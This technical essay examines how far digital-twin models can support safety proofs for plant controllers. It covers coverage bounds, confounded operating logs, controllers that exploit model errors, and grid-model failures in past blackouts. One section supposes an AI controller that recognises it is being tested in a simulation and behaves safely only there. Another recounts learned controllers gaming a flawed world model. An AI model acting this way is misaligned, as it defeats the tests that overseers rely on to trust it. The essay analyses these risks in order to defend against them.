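ConfID's ranges cover every recorded run, but a new run could still fall outside them. Lützow and colleagues bound the chance of this without assuming any particular distribution of errors. Suppose ConfID has fitted d widths to N independent runs. The confidence that a new run falls outside the model with probability at most ε is at least

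1 − Σ binom(N, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)^(N−i), summed from i = 0 to d − 1

where binom(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of N. The bound works because a few extreme runs, typically no more than d, determine the widths. If the model left out a large share of the plant's behaviour, a big sample would almost certainly have contained more extreme runs.

The pendulum model has five widths. With 500 runs, we can be more than 99.9999% confident that the model covers a new run with at least 95% probability. Raising the coverage to 98% takes about 1,160 runs. In 2,400 repetitions of a smaller test, the coverage fell below the 99% confidence bound five times, and up to 24 would have been acceptable.

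The same formula gives the effort needed for rarer failures. The table assumes five widths, the same confidence, and ten-minute runs done one after another.

| Chance that a new run falls outside the model | Runs needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 3.5 days |
| 2% | 1,160 | 8 days |
| 0.1% | About 23,000 | 5 months |
| One in a million | About 23 million | About 450 years |

Accepting less confidence doesn't help much. At 95% confidence, showing that the chance of leaving the model is at most one in a million per run still takes about 9 million ten-minute runs, or 174 years. Fitting a single width instead of five reduces that to 57 years. Even one in a million is not especially safe, because a year contains 52,560 runs, which makes the chance of leaving the model at least once that year about 5%.

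The calculation also assumes that the test runs and the future runs are independent draws from the same distribution. Ten-minute pieces cut from a year's log aren't independent, because neighbouring pieces share the same weather and the same deposits in the exchanger. Lützow and colleagues say that the guarantee does not hold under changed operating conditions. Five hundred runs with working cooling provide no evidence about a run in which the cooling fails. Engineers can stage cooling failures, but the bound then applies to the mixture of runs they chose, which may differ from the mixture that will occur in the plant. Installing a new controller can also change the distribution, even if nothing else in the plant changes.

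### Other ways to measure the gap

Sampling the error and adding it to the model predates ConfID. Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, described the whole gap between a simple model and a robot with one number. They gave the model and the robot the same command from the same starting point, measured how far apart the two ended up, and took the largest difference in N random trials. With confidence 1 − (1 − ε)^N, that number exceeds the error in a new trial with probability at least 1 − ε. This guarantee is ConfID's bound with d = 1.

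For small wheeled robots, 600 trials gave 99.5% coverage at 95% confidence, and a comparison with 2,400 trials supported that figure. For a four-legged robot, 100 trials gave 97%. Controllers chosen in simulation, with random errors up to the measured size added, then succeeded on the hardware in all 40 runs with the wheeled robots and all 10 with the four-legged one. But so few runs can't show that the failure rate is low. At 95% confidence, 40 successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 7%, and 10 successes with one of up to 26%. Random errors are also a weaker test than the worst sequence of errors, which a verifier would search for.

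A single error bound has to be large enough for the worst conditions, even if the model is usually more accurate. Suppose the tank's UA is uncertain by 0.5 kW/K. Over 40 seconds, this causes an error of 0.2 K at 60°C and 0.4 K at 80°C, because the exchanger carries more heat when the tank is hotter. A single bound would have to be 0.4 K everywhere.

In *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026) let the bound vary with the state and the command. They compared a simple model of a wheeled robot with a detailed simulator that includes random effects. They ran the simulator 1,000 times for each command at each of many sample states and averaged the results. They fitted a function that stays above the observed differences, then added margins for the states between samples and for error in the averages.

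A controller based on the earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 simulated runs, while one based on the new function hit none. The guarantee holds with about 96% probability, but it covers only the average path. For the tank, individual runs could reach 82°C even if the average path peaks at 76°C.

The fitted bound is also surprisingly large. It allows a position error of about 0.112 per step, almost regardless of conditions, although the robot's commands move it by at most 0.01 per step. The robot couldn't correct an error of that size in the same direction at every step, so the bound can't fully explain why it avoided every obstacle. Sangeerth and colleagues worked entirely in a simulator and leave measurements on real equipment to future work.

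Conformal prediction avoids some of these problems by measuring the error over a whole run. Geng and colleagues applied it to the learned camera models from the previous section. They ran the learned model and the reference system from the same random starting states and recorded the largest difference between each pair of runs. For 95% coverage from k pairs, they sorted these differences in ascending order and took the one ranked 0.95(k + 1), rounded up. Expanding the predicted sets by that value covers a whole new run with at least 95% probability, so the separate probabilities for its 20 steps don't need to be combined.

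This calculation shows why adding the guarantee cut the verifiable share of successful starting regions from 85% to 13% for the pole on a cart. The pole has to end within 12° of vertical. The conformal bound was 0.093, which is 5.3° for an angle in radians, so the learned model's own predictions had to stay within 6.7° of vertical. Many of the runs started at nearly that angle.

The guarantee is also an average over all starting states. Geng and colleagues divided the pole's starting states into 3,600 regions, and 95% coverage would still allow the model to be always wrong in 180 of them. In a plant, those could be the dangerous starting states. Conformal prediction also needs a large sample, with at least 999,999 runs required to give any bound that has a one-in-a-million chance of being exceeded.

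### How errors add up over a year

A plant has to be safe for years, so even rare departures from the model matter. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a specification proved for n steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

A year has 525,600 one-minute steps. If ε is one in a million, the formula guarantees only a 59% chance of a safe year. To guarantee a 99.9% chance, ε has to be about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Showing by sampling that ε is this small would take about 3,000 years of data, even with a single fitted width and 95% confidence. Changing the step length makes no difference, because ε has to change in proportion.

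Akella and colleagues tested their robot controllers in simulated runs of up to 200 steps. For a bound that covers 99.5% of single steps, the formula guarantees only a 37% chance that the bound holds at every step of a 200-step run.

This is much too pessimistic for many plants. Errors tend to cluster, because whatever makes the twin wrong at noon is probably still there a minute later. Suppose the twin is wrong in one minute out of a million on average, but always for 1,000 minutes at a time. Then the probability of a year without any error is 99.95%.

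The formula also counts every departure from the model as an accident. In the tank, however, a single error of 1 K where the proof allowed 0.2 K raises the bound from 78°C to 78.8°C, and the extra 0.8 K then fades. Only a much larger error or a long series of errors would use up the 2 K margin. If a monitor catches 99% of departures and a backup controller then keeps the plant safe, the effective ε falls from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, and the guaranteed probability of staying safe for a year rises from 59% to 99.5%.

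In other cases the formula is too optimistic, because it requires ε to hold in every step regardless of what happened before. If ε is only an overall frequency, the guaranteed figure for a year falls to 1 − nε, or 47%. More seriously, some errors aren't random. If C is 2,000 kJ/K in the twin but 1,000 kJ/K in the tank, the twin will be wrong about every cooling failure from the first day. Years of steady readings would suggest a tiny ε, but the first cooling failure would show that this estimate was meaningless.

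### What physical knowledge has to supply

If the disturbance set were large enough to include a cooling failure, no useful controller could pass. When the cooling stops at 60°C, the twin predicts that 100 kW will leave the tank but none does, which gives an error of 2 K in 40 seconds. At 80°C the error is 4 K. Covering that error requires w = 4 K, which makes the bound of 10w equal to 40 K.

A better approach is to give the failure its own model. Tang and Althoff did this for their robot arms, using separate equations and disturbance sets for free movement and for contact, plus an allowance for the moment of switching. For the tank, the model used in the backup controller's proof would work, since it assumes no cooling and needs only the heater's maximum power and a lower bound on C.

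The heater's rating and a circuit breaker limit its power, and the mass and specific heat of the contents give C, so neither number has to come from sampled runs. These limits apply from the first day, under any controller, and in conditions nobody has recorded. They can be wrong too, but staff can check them directly.

Dalrymple and colleagues make a similar point with bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, but the rate fell below 0.4% per decade after engineers gained a deeper theoretical understanding. They also suggest including the limits of the theory in the specification. The tank's heat balance has no term for steam, so this could mean proving that the liquid never boils as well as proving that it stays below 80°C.

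Knowledge of how a plant is built can also replace tests that would be too numerous to run. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard argument that if two protections each fail at most once in n times, and their failures are independent, both fail together at most once in n² times. If a controller's model fails in one run out of a thousand, and the hard-wired trip backing it up independently fails once in a thousand demands, both would fail together once in a million runs. Checking the two failure rates separately takes thousands of tests, while checking the combined rate directly would take millions. But no realistic number of tests can establish the independence, which has to follow from the design. For example, if the engineer used the same wrong value of C for the controller's proof and the trip's set point, that mistake would defeat both protections.

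## What can records made under the old controller show about a new one?

Coverage bounds assume that future runs will resemble the recorded ones. A new controller usually breaks this assumption because companies install one to run the plant differently. The log shows what happened under the settings that the old controller or the operators chose, but a safety claim about the new controller depends on what would have happened under other settings.

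### Operators who know more than the log

Suppose operators run the tank's heater at either 100 kW or 40 kW. On one day in five the exchanger is badly fouled, with a UA of only 2 kW/K. The operators can hear this in the cooling pump, and on those days they choose 40 kW. The log records the heater power and the temperature, but not the fouling.

| Share of days | UA (not in the log) | Power chosen | Logged temperature | Temperature if run at 100 kW |
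|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 kW/K | 100 kW | 60°C | 60°C |
| 20% | 2 kW/K | 40 kW | 60°C | 90°C |

A neural-network twin trained on this log would predict 60°C at either setting, and its predictions would match the log exactly. A new controller that always chose 100 kW would look safe on the twin, but the real tank would reach 90°C on one day in five. Ten more years of the same log wouldn't reveal the problem.

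*Causal Falsification of Digital Twins* (Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of error, which statisticians call unmeasured confounding. It occurs when something missing from the log affects both the action and the outcome. In the paper's example, drivers avoid braking hard when they know that their brake pads are old, so the data makes hard braking look effective on every car. A twin that only describes cars with new pads would match the data better than one that correctly describes the whole fleet.

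They call a twin interventionally correct if, for every starting state x₀ and every sequence of actions a, it satisfies

distribution of the twin's readings under a, starting from x₀ = distribution of the plant's readings if someone imposed a, starting from x₀

The words "if someone imposed" mean that a correct twin of the tank must predict 60°C with 80% probability and 90°C with 20% probability when someone imposes 100 kW regardless of how the pump sounds. It doesn't have to predict which days will reach 90°C.

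Cornish and colleagues then state a theorem that is standard in causal inference but, they suggest, less familiar to people who work on twins. If there is any chance that the recorded actions differ from a, no log, however long, determines what would happen under a without further assumptions. For example, another tank might stay at 60°C on fouled days even at 100 kW. Since nobody runs either tank at 100 kW on those days, the two logs are identical. No procedure that uses only the log can tell the tanks apart, so none can certify that a twin is interventionally correct.

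### Testing for errors instead

A log can still show that a twin is wrong. Cornish and colleagues build on bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990. Wherever the operators chose the action in question, the engineer uses the recorded outcome. Everywhere else, the engineer substitutes the lowest and then the highest possible outcome. If the tank's temperature must lie between 40°C and 100°C, its average under a constant 100 kW lies between

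0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56°C and 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100 = 68°C

The true average is 66°C, so a twin that predicts 70°C and one that predicts 60°C are both wrong. The records rule out 70°C no matter what the operators knew, but they are consistent with 60°C, so the second twin passes.

The same calculation for the probability of exceeding 80°C gives bounds of 0 and 20%. Based on the log, full power could never break the limit, or it could break it on one day in five. Passing this test is weak evidence for a safety case. Cornish and colleagues say that failing to find an error does not make a twin correct.

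The width of the bounds is the range of possible outcomes times the share of records in which the operators took other actions than the ones being evaluated. The records rarely contain an exact match for a long sequence of actions, so its bounds tend to be wide. Cornish and colleagues narrow them by looking only at cases with particular readings along the way, in which the operators were more likely to choose that sequence.

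In their case study, they tested the Pulse Physiology Engine, a program that simulates the human body, against the records of 11,677 intensive-care patients with sepsis. The actions were hourly doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure, given over four hours. They used 5% of the records to choose 1,442 hypotheses and the rest to test them. After correcting for the number of tests, they found errors in 10 of the 14 quantities they examined. For example, they rejected 24 of 94 hypotheses about chloride in the blood, which Pulse consistently underestimated.

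Comparing the twin directly with the records would have been misleading. In one pair of cases, Pulse's bicarbonate predictions were closer to the records in the case where the test proved the predictions wrong. The study shows that the method can find errors in a large working simulator, but it provides little evidence of how often industrial twins fail. Doctors respond to many things that hospital records leave out, whereas a typical plant controller responds to few things that are missing from the plant's records.

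### How far the theorem reaches into a plant

The theorem's further assumptions are often justified in plants. There is no confounding if every action depends only on recorded information and on randomness unrelated to the plant. An automatic controller meets this condition if the log contains the same readings the controller used. Fouling may still change the controller's commands, but only by changing a logged temperature.

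Cornish and colleagues also prove that there is no confounding if the recorded readings and actions completely determine what happens next. Few plants meet this condition exactly, but knowing the physics still helps. A heat-balance twin with a UA of 5 would predict 48°C at 40 kW, so the logged 60°C would leave a residual of 12 K on every fouled day, which an engineer would notice long before anyone installed a new controller.

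Manual overrides bring the confounding back, because operators usually take over after seeing or hearing something that may never reach the log. Deleting the override periods makes the problem worse, since it removes the unusual days and keeps the easy ones. It's better to keep them, record the reason for each override and apply the bounds. If operators overrode the controller 1% of the time, the probability of breaking the limit with the controller always in charge is uncertain by one percentage point. That may be good enough for comparing costs, but it's far too much uncertainty for a safety limit.

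Even without overrides, an automatic controller's log can be uninformative. Suppose the tank has a 150 kW heater, and its controller requests 100 kW at 60°C, with 10 kW less for every degree above that and 10 kW more for every degree below. If C is 2,000 kJ/K, UA is 5 kW/K and the cooling water is at 40°C, the temperature a minute later is

0.55T + 27

A tank with a C of 1,600, a UA of 2 and cooling water at 10°C follows the same equation. If nobody logs the water temperature, no one can tell the two tanks apart using data from this controller. But if a new controller held the heater at 150 kW, this poorly cooled tank would settle at 85°C and the well-cooled one at 70°C.

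*Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data* (2025) notes that parameters which are identifiable without a feedback controller may stop being identifiable with one. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, prove for a common class of linear models that ordinary operating records are enough to identify the model if the controller is complex enough, or the delay long enough, relative to the plant. Otherwise, someone has to disturb the plant deliberately to get the missing information.

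Statistical methods for judging a new controller from old data have the same limitation. Taufiq (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making*, explains that the usual estimates weight each record by how much more likely the new controller is than the old one to choose the recorded action. When the two controllers differ a lot, a few records get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. If the old controller made each of the new one's choices half the time, only one in 1,024 ten-step records would match the new controller throughout, and none would match if the old controller never made those choices.

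### Planned experiments

Choosing settings at random removes the confounding, because the choices no longer depend on what the operator notices, such as the sound of the pump. Hu and colleagues add a small probing signal to the controller's commands. In the example with two tanks, an extra 15 kW would warm the well-cooled tank by 1 K and the poorly cooled one by 1.25 K. The method chooses each step of the signal to give as much information as possible while keeping the disturbance to the plant's output within set limits. But it calculates the disturbance from its current estimate of the plant, so the limits are least reliable at the start, when that estimate is poor.

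Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, tested the value of such experiments at a large Google data centre. They trained one model on a week of records from the existing controllers and another on three hours of random changes to fans and valves. The week of records contained 56 times as much data, but the old controllers had kept the air leaving each cooling unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water, so a model could learn that difference without learning what the fans and valves do.

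Each model then ran the cooling for about a day. When temperatures and pressures were near their targets, the controller based on the experiment cost about 7% less in power and water. It also kept them near their targets more often. Another model used three hours of data from a controller that always chose whatever looked best at the time. Its costs were 27% higher than those of the model trained on random changes, so new data isn't enough without exploration. One day per model is a short trial, but the experiment-based controller was cheapest in all four combinations of water temperature and server load that the researchers compared.

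Lazic and colleagues sensibly kept their random changes within a range that past operation suggested was safe, so their experiment provides little evidence about conditions outside that range. The tank has the same problem. If operators tossed a coin each morning to choose between 100 kW and 40 kW, they would discover the danger of full power by heating the tank to 90°C on one day in ten.

A safer experiment would choose between 40 kW and 50 kW. On fouled days the tank would settle at 60°C or 65°C, which shows that UA is 2. The engineer could then calculate the 90°C without the tank having to reach it. But the calculation is correct only if the heat balance still holds at 90°C, and the experiment can't test that. If a reaction in the liquid starts at 75°C, neither the old log nor the safer experiment will show it.

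### Controllers that find the twin's errors

A new controller can also take the plant into conditions that the records don't cover, where the twin may be inaccurate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial on training controllers from fixed records, explains that the model is used in the states the new controller visits, which may differ from those in the records. If hotter liquid speeds up production, a controller might run the tank at 75°C when all the twin's data come from around 60°C.

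Optimisation makes this worse because it favours controllers that look better in the twin than they really are. Suppose 100 candidate controllers would all give a real peak temperature of 80°C, and the twin's prediction for each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 K. The candidate that looks coolest will have a predicted peak of about 77.5°C. With 10,000 candidates, that prediction falls to about 76.1°C, so a longer search leads to a larger error even though the twin is just as accurate.

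Researchers call this model exploitation. In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a controller entirely inside a neural network that imitated a video game about dodging fireballs. In early experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish. Ha and Schmidhuber then varied how random the learned model was and tested each controller in the actual game, where a run lasts at most 2,100 steps.

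| Randomness setting | Average steps survived in the learned model | Average steps survived in the game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A controller that moved at random survived for 210 steps in the game, slightly longer than the controllers that looked almost perfect in the model. The lowest setting is an extreme case, because the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did.

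A more accurate model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two controllers in the opposite order from their real performance. It proves that, for systems with finitely many states and actions, essentially every imperfect model is exploitable once the set of possible controllers is rich enough. This is true even among controllers that are close to the best.

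The result sounds worse than it is, since a tiny reversal between two nearly equal controllers counts. The paper therefore also limits the size of the reversals. Let δ be the model's largest error in the probabilities for one step, and let H be roughly the number of steps the controller looks ahead. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, the model and reality can't disagree about a pair by more than about

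H²δ

With δ = 0.0001, that is 0.01 for 10 steps and 1 for 100 steps. Short planning horizons also seem to help in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted and actual rewards for a simulated two-link pendulum and found only small differences, which it attributes to a short horizon and replanning at every step.

Searching through more controllers threatens a safety proof less than a score, provided the proof's disturbance set contains the twin's errors. The proof then already covers the worst combination of those errors. But engineers often fit the set to records made under the old controller. A set that covers 99% of those runs might cover far fewer under a new controller that optimisation has steered towards the kinds of runs in the other 1%.

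### Penalties and randomised parameters

A common remedy is to penalise the controller for entering states where the model is uncertain. Engineers often estimate this uncertainty by training several networks and measuring how much they disagree. The estimate is too low when all the networks make the same mistake. If five networks trained on steady tank readings all miss a cooling failure, they will agree with each other, and the model will wrongly be treated as reliable there. Penalties also keep the controller near the old data, which prevents some of the improvement that the company wanted.

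Good benchmark scores are also weak evidence that these penalties protect against errors in a twin. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model with the exact one, which should have been ideal. Methods that rely on the penalties then failed completely on most of the tasks. These methods simulate only a few steps at a time, starting from recorded states. Training never tries any action from a state that appears only at the last step, so it can greatly overestimate that state's value, and the controller heads towards it. The penalties had been suppressing this fault in the training method, but with an exact model they fell to zero.

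Another remedy is to vary the twin's parameters during training, so that a controller can't depend on one exact value. For the tank, each training run could draw C from between 1,000 and 2,000 kJ/K. This helps with parameters that somebody thought to vary, but varying C can't make up for a reaction missing from the heat balance. Too much variation also hurts. In the fireball game, the most random setting produced a worse controller than the second most random.

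*Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (2026), a survey on controlling mobile networks, recommends narrowing the range of parameters with measurements from the real network. It warns that a twin can match every individual statistic and still give wrong results for a controller. It then suggests limited training on the real network, either with a safety system that can block commands or in shadow mode, where the controller's proposed commands are not carried out. Shadow mode is safe, but it only shows what the new controller would do in states that the old controller produces.

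*Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026) alternates between the twin and the physical system. The twin evaluates possible controllers and experiments, and data from the next physical run corrects the twin. This approach is probably the most direct answer to exploitation, because the new data comes from the states the new controller reaches. It is least useful near a safety limit, where a physical run is dangerous.

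*RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing a model without new runs by having people choose the more physically realistic of two simulated sequences. On a simulated maze, 1,600 such choices raised the accuracy of the model's predictions from 87.6% to 97.2%, but a program that knew the right answers made the choices in place of people. The method targets obvious mistakes such as walking through walls, and its developers don't expect it to teach a model thermodynamics. Few people could tell from two heating curves which value of C was right.

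### A controller that recognises the twin

A general-purpose AI model used as the controller may also be able to detect that it is connected to a simulated plant, and may act differently there. A twin can contain many clues, such as thermometer noise that is too regular, readings that never go missing, and operator notes that are never confused. The controller could then keep the tank below 80°C in all 10,000 simulated runs and behave differently in the real plant. Adding more runs wouldn't fix this, because they would contain the same clues.

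Even a small network with no intention to deceive can come to depend on a quirk of the twin during training. Ha and Schmidhuber's controller could read the learned model's internal state, which they thought made the model easier to manipulate. Engineers can make the twin more realistic by replaying recorded noise and faults, but they can't easily show that they have removed every clue.

A proof over all the inputs the plant can produce doesn't have this weakness, because it covers the controller's response to every possible reading, whether or not the controller treats that reading as real. The inputs must include everything the controller receives, such as timestamps, error messages and gaps in the data. A proof that covered only the smooth readings a twin generates would have the same weakness as the tests.

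General-purpose models are far too large for the verifiers described earlier, but engineers can put a simple, verified program between the model and the heater. If that program enforces the tank's control envelope, the barrier certificate applies regardless of what the model has inferred about where it is running.

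## Why did power-grid models miss real disturbances?

Every kind of proof described so far needs a model that allows for everything the plant can do. Power grids are a good test of how hard that is, because engineers have simulated them for decades and measure them continuously, and large failures lead to long public investigations. Investigators compared models with recordings after a blackout in western North America in 1996 and a disturbance in Texas in 2022, and they used simulations to study the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. These cases show how grid models go wrong but are poor evidence of how often, because no one investigates when the model is right.

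Few of the models were live twins. Planners simulate possible faults in advance to decide how much power the lines can safely carry. Control rooms come closer, because a program called a state estimator works out the grid's present voltages and flows from measurements, and other programs then calculate what would happen if a line or generator failed.

### Western North America, 1996

The generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, as if connected by springs. After a disturbance, groups of generators in different regions can swing against each other, sending power back and forth along the lines between them. These swings normally die out.

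On 10 August 1996, a power line in the Pacific Northwest sagged close to a tree and short-circuited. The 1,300 MW it was carrying shifted to other lines, and two of those failed about five minutes later. Around the same time, faulty protection equipment began shutting down 13 generators at the McNary hydroelectric station. Power started to swing about once every four seconds, and the swings grew. Seventy-five seconds after the McNary shutdowns began, the lines to California disconnected. The grid broke into four parts, and 7.49 million customers lost power.

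Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt fed the recorded sequence of events into the region's standard model, which utilities had assembled from their own data (*Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, 1999). In the simulation, the swings died out, the voltage did not decline, and the frequency fell only 60% as far as it had in reality. The simulation also held the power on a direct-current line to California constant, but the power on the real line had begun to swing with the rest of the grid.

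They made five changes before the simulation matched the recordings:

1. They replaced a simple two-ended model of the direct-current line with one that had all four of its terminals and their control systems.
2. They added the automatic control that raised output at three hydroelectric stations after the McNary generators shut down. Simulations of this kind usually left it out.
3. They stopped large steam turbines from responding to the fall in frequency, because a real boiler can take minutes to respond.
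4. They modelled how power stations near the lower Columbia River were actually controlling voltage, including one where an operator had intervened by hand.
5. They changed how customers' demand responds to voltage, adding motors to represent the air conditioners and irrigation pumps of a summer Saturday.

The table compares the corrected model with the recordings. Damping measures how quickly swings shrink, so negative damping means they grow. At −7.62%, each swing is about 60% larger than the one before.

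| Stage | Recorded | Corrected model |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the oscillations | 0.266 Hz, 0% damping | 0.247 Hz, 0% damping |
| After other stations raised their output | 0.242 Hz, −2.66% | 0.237 Hz, −2.62% |
| Just before the break-up | 0.217 Hz, −7.62% | 0.208 Hz, −6.35% |

Fresher data would not have prevented the original error. Kosterev and colleagues started their simulation from measurements made minutes before the break-up, so a perfectly synchronised twin with the same equations would have made the same wrong prediction.

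A modest disturbance set wouldn't have made a safety proof valid either, because it is enough only when errors fade over time, as they do in the tank. Swings also faded in the standard grid model, but in the real grid each swing was up to 1.6 times as large as the one before.

The corrected model's success is less impressive than it looks in the table, because Kosterev and colleagues tested the model on the same event they had adjusted it to fit. Some of their changes have separate support. For example, blocking the steam turbines' response brought the simulated frequency very close to the recorded one. The change to customers' demand has the least support. They made it because the simulation still had more damping than the real grid, but a different error in the model could have caused the excess damping.

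### Testing one power station at a time

The blackout led the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that runs much of the Northwest's transmission, to test its models of individual power stations. From 1999 it used phasor measurement units (PMUs), instruments that record voltage, current and frequency many times a second, timed by a shared clock. Engineers feed the recorded voltage and frequency at a station's connection point into the station's model, then compare the power the model predicts with the power the station delivered. Errors elsewhere in the grid model can't affect the result.

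*Model Validation Using Synchrophasor Data* (Silverstein, Kosterev et al., 2014) reports that 60 to 70% of the models that station owners supplied did not accurately predict how their stations behaved in real disturbances. Many of these models came from formal tests, which usually require taking the station offline and may leave out the extreme conditions that matter most.

The comparison can also reveal a fault in the station itself. In 2009, Bonneville's engineers noticed that the generators at Grand Coulee dam had not responded to an oscillation as their model predicted. A good model let them suspect that a stabiliser, a control that damps swings, wasn't working, and the station's operator confirmed it. Engineers had also built a model of the Columbia nuclear station from four disturbances, then checked and recalibrated it with ten later ones. This is a much better test than fitting a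 model to a single blackout.

Good models of individual stations did not ensure a good model of the whole grid. In July 2012, 16 years after the blackout, Arizona lost 1,700 MW of generation. The western grid model still failed to predict the frequency closely, even though the region had become unusually careful about checking its models. The model's predictions improved after engineers used PMU data to recalibrate the controls that adjust generators' output.

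### Odessa, Texas, 2022

Solar farms, batteries and many wind turbines connect to the grid through inverters, electronic devices whose response to a disturbance depends largely on software. On 4 June 2022, a lightning arrestor failed on the high-voltage network near Odessa, Texas. *Odessa Disturbance 2* (2022), a presentation by the grid operator ERCOT, gives the measurements. Voltage fell to 71% of normal near Odessa and reached 110% near Del Rio. The grid lost 2,560 MW of generation, including 1,709 MW from 14 solar farms. Frequency fell from 60 to 59.7 Hz and took 80 seconds to recover.

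According to Shattuck's *Why Aren't We Predicting Large-Scale Disturbances?*, neither the simplified models that planners use for whole grids nor the detailed electromagnetic models that follow the shape of the voltage wave could reproduce how the roughly 1,700 MW of inverter-based generation had behaved. Shattuck was an engineer at the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the continent's grids.

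ERCOT learned why many of the inverters had shut down from calls with their manufacturer and the solar farms' owners about 11 weeks after the event. In an update, ERCOT (2022) attributed about 1,100 MW of the loss to one manufacturer's inverters, which had detected too much current, too much voltage or a jump in phase. A phase jump is a sudden shift in the timing of the voltage wave, and these inverters tripped if it exceeded 15 degrees, or about 0.7 milliseconds on a 60 Hz grid.

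The phase-jump rule is meant to protect people repairing local power lines. If a section of line loses its connection to the grid, nearby solar panels must stop feeding it. The inverters needed the rule for a product certification, but it was not required for the high-voltage grid or to protect the inverters themselves. The manufacturer recommended raising the threshold to 35 degrees or turning the rule off.

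A grid model with the correct network equations would still show such a solar farm running if the model lacked this rule or had the wrong threshold. PMUs recorded the fault and the loss of power, but the rule was in the inverters' software, so someone had to ask about it to learn of it.

### Settings in the field and in the models

NERC (2025) later checked whether owners' models contained the settings installed in their equipment. It compared data for 150 inverter-based facilities from three sources: the settings owners reported from the field, the model files they submitted, and the model planners use for the whole interconnected grid.

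| Setting | Field matches owner's model file | Owner's file matches grid-wide model | Field matches grid-wide model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the facility responds to frequency changes | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| Strength of response to high frequency | 40% | 45% | 30% |
| Strength of response to low frequency | 41% | 70% | 46% |
| Threshold for low-voltage mode | 38% | 69% | 27% |
| Threshold for high-voltage mode | 52% | 66% | 37% |

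The two voltage thresholds determine when a facility stops normal operation and switches to its emergency response. The low-voltage threshold in the grid-wide model matched the value in the field in only 27% of cases. Most owners' files already differed from the field values, and more values changed between those files and the grid-wide model.

These percentages don't measure how wrong a simulation would be, because some mismatches may be too small to matter. The field values may also contain mistakes. Many owners didn't have their settings readily available and relied on manufacturers or consultants to fill in the forms, which made NERC doubt the quality of the data that planners receive. But owners who can't readily find a facility's settings are also unlikely to notice when its model is out of date.

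NERC's *Essential Actions to Industry* (May 2025) raised the matter to a Level 3 alert, which lists actions NERC considers essential. It counted more than 15,000 MW of unexpected generation losses in major events since 2016. Planning studies had not predicted these events, and NERC could not replicate them afterwards in its own studies.

The alert asks owners to confirm that the installed equipment matches what engineers studied, and to record every later change to the equipment or its model. It mentions firmware updates that reset controls to factory values, which can make the equipment and its model diverge without leaving a physical trace. It also asks grid companies to specify how inverters should behave during disturbances, including phase jumps.

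Companies had to respond to the alert by August 2025, but they face no penalty for ignoring the actions it called for. The alert therefore gives little reason to expect better models, since NERC had already found that owners were not following its earlier voluntary recommendations. NERC expected the alert's data to help with binding standards, which it was developing separately.

### Spain and Portugal, 2025

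On 28 April 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because voltage rose too high. It was the first European blackout of its kind, according to the investigation page of ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators (*28 April 2025 Blackout*, 2026).

Voltage depends on reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without delivering net energy. Equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. A heavily loaded line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one produces it.

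Two oscillations appeared in the half hour before the collapse. Operators damped them by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage. Most Spanish wind and solar farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, so when one shut down, its absorption stopped too. The voltage then rose further and triggered more shutdowns.

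ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the investigation's results, gives the main sequence of events. A transformer near Granada disconnected 355 MW of generation at 12:32:57, and Badajoz lost 727 MW 19 seconds later. Another 928 MW followed within about a second. Automatic systems then disconnected customers because the frequency was falling. This is the normal response to a shortage of generation, but here it reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage again.

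In their coordination calculations that morning, the operators had rated the grid secure against the loss of any single component, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Such a calculation can miss a collapse if it leaves out relays, which disconnect equipment when a measurement passes a set limit and can turn one loss into many.

Many of the relays had the wrong settings. ENTSO-E found generators whose protection did not meet requirements, and Digital Substation puts the number of non-compliant trips at ten or more. Some generators disconnected instantly in response to voltage measured away from their grid connection. Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, notes that early trips happened while the transmission voltage was still below Spain's upper limit of 435 kV. A model that assumed every generator followed the rules would have shown some of these generators staying connected.

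ENTSO-E found that some conventional power stations also broke the rules, providing the required reactive power less than the 75% of the time that the rules demanded. A safety proof would assume that plants follow these rules, and investigators found that assumption to be false only after the blackout.

### What investigators could and could not reconstruct

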